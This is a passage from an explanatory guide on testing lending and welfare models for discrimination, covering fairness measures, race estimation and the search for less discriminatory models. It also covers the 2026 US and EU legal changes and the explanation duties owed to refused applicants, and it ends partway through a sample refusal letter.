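A model can infer race or sex from other inputs. Postcodes, employers and lengths of credit history differ between groups, and a model with hundreds of features can combine several weak clues into a fairly good guess. The bank can measure this by training a second model to predict applicants' race from the credit model's inputs. If the second model does much better than chance, the credit model could be using the same information.

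Lenders often check features one at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on US lending. A former regulator said that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of features. A green feature has a clear link to creditworthiness, a yellow one needs more analysis, and staff may not use a red one. Such a list will catch an obvious stand-in for race, but it can miss features that look harmless individually and stand in for race when combined.

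Leaving out an attribute can also make scores less accurate. Suppose a lender's applicants who changed jobs twice in a year are half men and half women, and 14% of the men and 8% of the women default. A model without sex as an input might predict an 11% risk for all of them. If the bank refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 10%, it then refuses the whole group, including the women, whose actual default rate is below the threshold.

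In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind at a large US online lending platform that used neither race nor gender. They examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform had aimed for relatively high returns from Black borrowers and from men, so its targets do not explain the lower returns on their loans.

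Coots and colleagues audited a lending platform that withheld its risk score, so they trained a model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but they conclude that doing so would break fair lending law. It would also tend to make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers, so a more accurate model does not always help a disadvantaged group. The audit covers only one platform, which had to estimate each borrower's race and gender.

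### Four measures on one example

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay. The bank approves 700, of whom 660 repay. In group B, 600 would repay. The bank approves 500, of whom 465 repay.

Fairness measures for credit usually count approval as the positive result, so a false positive here is an approved borrower who defaults. (In the earlier batch of 1,000 applicants, the positive result was a refusal.)

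| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants whom the bank approves | 700 of 1,000 = 70% | 500 of 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom the bank approves | 660 of 800 = 82.5% | 465 of 600 = 77.5% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would default whom the bank approves | 40 of 200 = 20% | 35 of 400 = 8.75% |
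| Precision | Share of approved borrowers who repay | 660 of 700 = 94.3% | 465 of 500 = 93.0% |

The bank's *approval-rate ratio*, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio, is 50% divided by 70%, or 0.71. This is below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold in the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Reviewers in other fields have borrowed this rule of thumb.

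The model does well on *equal precision*. The bank's loans to the two groups are about equally sound, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

*Equal true positive rates* matter most to applicants who would repay. The bank refuses 135 of the 600 such applicants in group B (22.5%) and 140 of the 800 in group A (17.5%). A five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size.

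The model is furthest from meeting the *equal false positive rates* criterion. Applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

In practice, the bank can calculate only the approval rates and, about a year later, the precision. The other two measures also depend on the refused applicants, so the bank must estimate them statistically or run a trial of random lending.

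### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links three of these measures in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group who would repay, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

The identity follows from counting. In a group of n people, p × n would repay, and multiplying this by the true positive rate gives the number of repayers the bank approves. Multiplying that number by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of approved people who default. Dividing this by the (1 − p) × n people who would default gives the false positive rate. For group A, the rate is 4 × 0.0606 × 0.825, or 20%. For group B, it is 1.5 × 0.0753 × 0.775, or 8.75%.

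The first factor, 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, depends only on the share of each group that would repay. If the bank gave both groups a precision of 94% and a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rates would still be about 20% for group A and 8% for group B. If a bank approves at least some people who would repay, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups repay at the same rate or no approved borrower defaults.

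Narrowing the gap in approvals also changes the other measures. If the bank approved 60 more people from group B, the approval-rate ratio would reach 0.80. If 45 of those 60 repaid, the true positive rate in group B would rise to 85%, higher than in group A, and precision would fall to 91.1%.

The bank therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and record why. A lender worried about wrongly refusing reliable people would give most weight to true positive rates. A welfare agency that uses a model to choose whom to investigate should probably look first at how often the model flags honest people in each group.

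Each measure can also mislead on its own. Coots and colleagues point out that a low approval rate may reflect real differences in risk. Default rates among borrowers have a similar weakness. Even if a lender estimated every applicant's risk of default perfectly and refused everyone above 10%, the group with more of its borrowers just below 10% would default more often. Coots and colleagues compared returns partly for this reason.

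### Finding out who belongs to which group

The bank needs to know each applicant's group to calculate any of these measures. US mortgage lenders ask applicants for their race and sex, though applicants may decline to answer. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids the question but allows it when a lender is testing itself for discrimination. Black and colleagues found that lenders generally do not collect this data outside mortgages, partly because regulators have accepted estimates instead.

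The usual method of estimating race is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a person's surname with her address. Suppose that 25% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 75% are White, and that 6 of every 100,000 Black adults in the country and 2 of every 100,000 White adults live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying these figures gives 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for Black and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for White, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 50%. A bank can count her as half a person in each group, or assign her to a group only if the probability passes a cut-off.

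A high cut-off misses many people. Baines and Courchane (2014) reported that an 80% cut-off correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black applicants. Their study was for a lenders' trade association that opposed the CFPB's use of the method against car lenders, but the problem is real, because many Black Americans have common surnames and live in mixed neighbourhoods.

Mistakes in the estimates can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. Suppose the method puts 20% of each group in the example into the other group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. The apparent approval rate would fall from 70% to 66% for group A and rise from 50% to 54% for group B. The ratio would then be 0.82, so the model would appear to pass the four-fifths rule. But if the Black applicants misclassified as White are richer than other Black applicants, those still classified as Black have a lower approval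 rate, and the gap looks larger than it is.

Lenders often have no data on attributes such as disability and no method of estimating them. One engineer told Black and colleagues that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex because lenders believed this satisfied regulators.

The EU's GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion or health, which makes it hard to collect even for a fairness test. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended this legal basis to deployers and to other AI systems. An organisation relying on it must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias. Under these conditions, a bank that buys its credit model can test the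 model on its own applicants without relying on the vendor. It still has to persuade applicants to state their ethnicity, and those who agree may differ from those who do not.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the review shows a disparity, the bank can look for another model that predicts about as well and has a smaller effect on the disadvantaged group. Such a model often exists because two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a lender can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

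Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a simple search called *drop-one*, in which staff remove one feature, retrain the model and see what changes. Several thought it inadequate for machine learning models, and overlapping features can make its results misleading, as happened in Pinterest's tests. A few lenders instead trained thousands of models with different settings and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

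The size of that tolerance can determine the result. Suppose the bank has these four candidate models, with invented figures. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk.

| Candidate | AUC | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current model | 0.752 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Without time at current address | 0.751 | 69% | 52% | 0.75 |
| With smaller decision trees | 0.749 | 69% | 54% | 0.78 |
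| Without recent credit enquiries | 0.738 | 66% | 55% | 0.83 |

A bank that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps its current model. A bank that accepts a 1% fall in AUC chooses the smaller trees, and one that accepts a 2% fall chooses the model without recent enquiries. Under this last model, the ratio rises partly because the bank refuses more people in group A, which helps nobody in group B. The bank should therefore also check how many more people in group B get loans, and whether they are likely to repay.

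Some lenders accept no loss of performance to reduce a disparity. A vendor told Black and colleagues that modellers would call a difference of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they can hardly call a similar loss intolerable when it would reduce a disparity. The bank in the running example lets the owner release a retrained version whose AUC has fallen by 0.01, so it would struggle to justify rejecting the smaller trees over a loss of 0.003.

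The law has never set a clear tolerance. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have described an acceptable alternative as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or one that serves the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. The bank should choose its tolerance before it sees the candidate models, so that nobody can adjust the rule to keep a model they prefer.

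Critics object that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The lender sets the cost of training one more model and the value of a given reduction in disparity. It keeps training models until a statistical upper limit on the expected benefit of one more falls below the cost. The lender can also use the calculation as evidence in court that it searched for long enough.

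Hays and colleagues tried this on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. A basic search should therefore be affordable for most lenders. However, the limit applies only to the training procedure that the lender repeats. A search with different features or a different kind of model might find something much better.

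Part of the winning model's lead may also be due to chance in the test data, so the bank should measure the disparity again on applications that were not used to choose the model.

### The change to US credit law in July 2026

The search for alternatives comes from the law on *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral rules that harm a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A claim usually has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The lender then shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need equally well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing algorithms.

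For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026, and the regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for it. *Disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, remains unlawful. It is also still unlawful for a lender to design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

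The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", and the CFPB finds no similar phrase in ECOA. When the Federal Reserve wrote the original effects test in 1977, it relied only on congressional committee reports. One, from the Senate, stated that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB considers such reports too weak to override the text.

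The agency also gave practical and constitutional reasons. It fears that lenders worried about liability will consider race when setting policies, or will avoid new methods that could widen access to credit. It believes balancing results by race in this way could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that "on the basis of" does cover effects. The Supreme Court used that phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, and Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote ECOA's protections. NCLC adds that Congress has amended ECOA several times without removing the test.

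Other critics pointed to a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that, like ECOA, has no wording about effects. The CFPB replied that closely related parts of that act do have such wording, as well as an exemption that would be pointless if these claims did not exist, and that ECOA has neither.

Courts have not settled the dispute. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under ECOA. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims and two have assumed, without deciding, that the law allows them. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions accepting the claims, on other grounds. The CFPB is right that these courts gave little reasoning, but it cites no appeals court that has rejected the claims.

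Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders and other clients, and SolasAI develops software. They sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to a later Consumer Finance Monitor article. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

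The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs also challenge the rule's narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and its limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

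### What remains under housing and state law

A lender that stopped testing for disparate impact in July would still run several risks. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and, according to NCLC, other loans that finance home improvements or repairs. If the applicant in the running example wanted the $10,000 to repair a roof, the act could apply to the lender's decision to refuse her. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

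Many states have their own credit discrimination laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's summary, notes that courts and agencies have interpreted New York's and Illinois's laws to allow disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. Greenberg Traurig adds that private plaintiffs can still argue that ECOA itself covers disparate impact, because courts need not defer to the CFPB's interpretation.

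ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. That defence does not cover claims under state law.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association claims that the rule would let a plaintiff rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not require the plaintiff to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically significant. It also objects that the rule requires businesses in housing and home lending to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported the suit.

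Lenders still have good reason to test for disparate impact, but less assurance about how to do it. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could go on estimating applicants' race for this purpose. The agency declined, saying the guidance they wanted would be too detailed for a regulation.

### When a correction is itself disparate treatment

Suppose the bank wants to raise its approval-rate ratio from 0.71 to 0.80. The simplest way would be to approve applicants from group B at a higher predicted risk than applicants from group A. Two people with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment. Using race as an input to the model has the same problem, even if it makes the scores more accurate.

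Other methods use race only during training. For example, the data scientists could penalise the model for gaps between groups, and the finished model would score applicants without using their race. Many lenders consider this too risky. Black and colleagues do not think the law forbids it. One engineer they interviewed had used such a method and found it far more effective than drop-one.

A more cautious approach is to train many models without race and use results by racial group only to choose among them. Lawyers at one lender approved this because nobody changed a model directly in response to applicants' race. Another lender let its modellers estimate the disparity only a limited number of times, so that they could not work towards a chosen racial result by trial and error.

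The safest corrections change the process for everyone. The bank could fix a feature that is often wrong, add evidence of rent payments, or have an employee review every applicant near the threshold. It should record the business reason for the change and its effect on each group.

The 2026 rule may make even the cautious approach riskier. A lender now breaks ECOA if it uses neutral criteria as proxies, intending the "advantaging" of people because of a protected attribute. Someone refused credit under a new model could argue that the lender chose it to favour another race. The lender could reply that it used the same sound criteria for everybody and chose the model before anyone applied. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because its results differed by race. The Court added that an employer may consider, when designing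 a test, how to make it fair to people of all races. That case concerned employment, and it is uncertain how far today's Court would apply the same distinction to credit.

Under the rule, for-profit lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes. These programmes serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans.

### Bias audits in New York City

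Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary that includes the ratios between groups' rates, and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, which selects one group at half the rate of the most selected group.

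For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from only 13. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or it may have seen a poor result and concluded that the law did not apply. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

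Enforcement was weak too. The city relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two in two years. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Staff on the city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

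Job applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them or how it treated others, so they can't easily complain. In fair lending, by contrast, Black and colleagues found that every regulated lender in their study had staff who tested for discrimination, mainly because examiners regularly visited and asked to see the results. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB dropped disparate impact, so lenders may test less now.

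### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam put far more effort into fairness but still failed to achieve it. The city developed a model, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for staff to investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

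Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and past benefit claims. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, although it had no input for nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the model wrongly flagged both groups at about the same rate.

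In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on consultants.

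One likely cause is that the past investigations differed from the new applications. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the training data reflected their suspicions as well as the applicants' behaviour. Reweighting balanced the errors on those records but could not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Each group probably also had few enough wrongly flagged people for chance to affect the comparison.

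The city found the problem before it relied on the model because it ran a live trial and measured errors by group. The bank could do the same during the shadow run of a new version, but it would at first see only the approval rates for each group, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers could investigate an application and soon learn whether the flag was right.

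## What the law requires an explanation to say

A loan applicant who suspects that a model treated her unfairly can do little until she knows why the lender refused her. Several laws entitle her to some explanation, but they differ in who must give it, what it must contain and what she can do with it.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | What triggers it | What it must contain | Deadline | What she can do next |
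|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lender | Refusal of credit, or worse terms | Specific principal reasons, or the right to ask for them | 30 days after a complete application | Dispute errors in her credit report |
| GDPR | Whoever makes the automated decision, sometimes a credit agency | A significant, solely automated decision | Which of her data the model used, and how | One month after she asks, or up to three in complex cases | Contest the decision, ask for a person to intervene |
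| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | A significant decision that relies on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Nothing further under this article |
| Colorado | Deployer | An adverse outcome that a system "materially influenced" | The decision, the system's role, her rights | 30 days after the decision | Correct data, ask for human review |
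| California | Larger businesses | Use of a system that replaces human decision-making | The system's purpose, logic and output | 45 days after she asks, with a possible extension | Opt out, or appeal to a person |

### US credit law

ECOA and Regulation B apply whether a model, a fixed rule or a loan officer made the decision. If the adverse action notice does not give the reasons for a refusal, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

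The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so the bank in the running example cannot just write that she scored 12% and the limit is 10%. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of a car counted against her, the lender has to say so in the notice, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

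The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can state "Proportion of card limits in use is too high" without giving her figure or the level that would have been acceptable. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the credit bureau, explain that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score. These factors may differ from the reasons for the refusal, because the lender's own model also uses information such as her income. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider or to have a person review her application.

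The CFPB once gave more detailed advice about AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against picking the nearest item from Regulation B's list of sample reasons when it was not the real reason. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped might have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

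The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duties remain because they come from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB's July 2026 changes to Regulation B concerned discrimination and did not change the notice rules. But lenders no longer have the agency's guidance on how much detail they must give about unusual data, so they must judge that themselves.

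### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

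Credit agencies used to argue that they did not have to give people this information because they only supplied scores and the lender made the decision. SCHUFA, the main German agency, made this argument against a woman who could not get a loan after it gave her a poor score. It had told her roughly how scoring worked but kept the weights secret.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in Case C-634/21 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would owe her nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

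A lender that uses its own model must itself provide the explanation. Having an employee sign every refusal doesn't remove this duty if the employee nearly always follows the score. The Court gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the duty applies, so there will be disputes about lenders whose staff sometimes overrule it.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information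 or properly explain why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice what the firm must do in practice.

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right to an explanation. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, that purpose is mainly to let the person give her view of the decision and contest it. The company that made the decision must therefore describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A general account of how credit scoring works would fail this test, and so would the formula. A model's thousands of parameters describe completely how it works, but an applicant could not use them to find a mistake.

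The Court suggested that it could help to tell an applicant how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not require this. For example, a bank might tell her that it would have approved her if she had been using 45% of her card limits instead of 91%. She would then know that card use mattered, and she could challenge the 91% figure if it was wrong. However, a single example like this could mislead her, because it might leave out a missed payment that mattered just as much.

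Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally excluded access if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Data Protection Report notes uncertainty about how authorities would protect a secret during this process and whether they have the expertise to assess one. It is also unclear what a firm must provide if its own developers do not fully understand the model, because even a careful explanation may be only approximate.

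In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed and keep the right to have a person intervene. A company could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the same decision. The AI Act amendments that became law in 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not change Article 22. It is unclear whether the EU has adopted the GDPR proposal, so a lender should plan for the existing wording unless it can confirm a change.

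### Consumer credit and Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. For consumer loans, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 narrows it through national laws that were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view and request a review. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay, and mention the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

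Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering jobs, education, public benefits and most other uses in Annex III. People can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful" explanations of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if an employee made the final decision, as long as it relied on the output. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will matter most to people whose cases a human also considered, such as job applicants assessed by a recruiter.

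Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. But a lender probably has no obligations under it until December 2027, when the rules that classify credit models as high-risk begin to apply.

### Colorado's act

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the legislature dropped the earlier law's impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relied on disclosure instead. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the act covers companies of any size, as well as nonprofits.

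The act covers more technology than the US bank guidance or the EU AI Act. It defines automated decision-making technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output that helps to decide about a person. The technology does not have to learn from data, so software that applies the rule "refuse if income is below $20,000" could count. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) supports this reading with an example in which an organisation must explain a refusal that followed automatically from an income limit of $75,000. The bank's letter-drafting system probably falls outside the act, which excludes tools that people use solely to draft documents for human review and does not treat communicating a decision as a consequential decision.

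A system is covered only if it "materially influences" the decision. The Colorado General Assembly defined this to mean that the output is more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The credit model qualifies because the bank's software refuses applicants on the model's score alone.

Material influence is harder to judge when an employee makes the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. Under the first, almost any real effect on the outcome would count. Under the second, the output's effect could be treated as too minor to count (*de minimis*) if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both tests presume material influence if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matched it. According to Crenshaw's *Comments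 on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the second test in its October draft. So if a loan officer saw the 12% score and refused the applicant, the bank would have to show that the officer had studied substantial other evidence and had the knowledge and authority to decide differently.

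Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it applies even to an officer who independently reached the same conclusion as the score. This is true, but only the bank has evidence of how its officer decided, so it seems reasonable to ask the bank to produce it. The bank could make this easy by having officers record a view before they see the score.

The deployer must first post a prominent notice that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must then describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of data it used. Without a decision log, the deployer could easily give the person the wrong version number.

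The Colorado act does not explicitly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law added that requirement in its August draft, under which companies would have to give specific principal reasons, any score that contributed to them, and any factor that led to automatic refusal. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law. It could withhold trade secrets but would have to tell the person that it had done so. The company would therefore make the first judgement about secrecy, whereas in the EU an authority or court decides.

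The draft also required companies to name every source of data, including the original source of data obtained through a broker. Crenshaw reports that the October draft kept this requirement, and calls it infeasible for companies with many vendors.

After an adverse decision, the person can ask for her data and correct factual errors in it. If the credit bureau wrongly recorded a missed payment, she can correct that record and then ask the bank to reconsider. She cannot demand a correction to a score or prediction, though the October draft would have let her see it.

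She can also ask for *meaningful human review*, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. The final rules specify when a company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the bank should check whether its collections model also needs notices.

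The act has no general exemption for banks. Insurers already subject to a Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business. Most health-care providers and health plans are largely exempt, but the act still covers their employment decisions, and they must give patients some notices. The act's main duties also don't apply to fraud prevention or to medical devices under FDA oversight.

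Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and applicants cannot sue under the act. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for more time at the October hearing. The privacy group EPIC and others wanted stronger rules. The department had adopted the rules by 2 December, and they may differ in detail from both drafts.

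xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear whether any suspension will extend to the new act after 1 January, so a lender would be unwise to count on one.

### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only if a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. An employee counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and can change the decision. A bank whose loan officers meet these conditions would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's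 could still apply.

People in California have stronger rights before the decision. A business must tell them in advance how the system works and what happens if they opt out. With some exceptions, it must either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They can also ask how the system processed their data and what output it produced.

Many lenders will have few obligations under these rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes most of what a bank collects for a loan. The rules matter more to employers because no equivalent exemption covers job applicants' information.

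### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the woman in the running example lives in Colorado and applies again on 11 January 2027. Version 3.3 of the model gives her 12%, and the bank refuses her. These are the main parts of a letter that would meet US credit law. The details are invented.

> We cannot approve your application for a $10,000 personal loan. Our principal reasons are that you are using too much of your credit card limits and that you missed a payment too recently. We used a report from [name, address and telephone number of the credit bureau]. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can ask the bureau for a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. Your VantageScore 4.0 on 11 January was 612, on a scale from 300 to 850. The main factors that lowered it were [up to four factors].

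The bank must add its own name and address and a standard statement about credit discrimination that names its federal regulator.

This letter does not meet Colorado's requirements, because it does not mention the model, the source of further information, or the rights to correction and human review. The bank could add the following paragraph.

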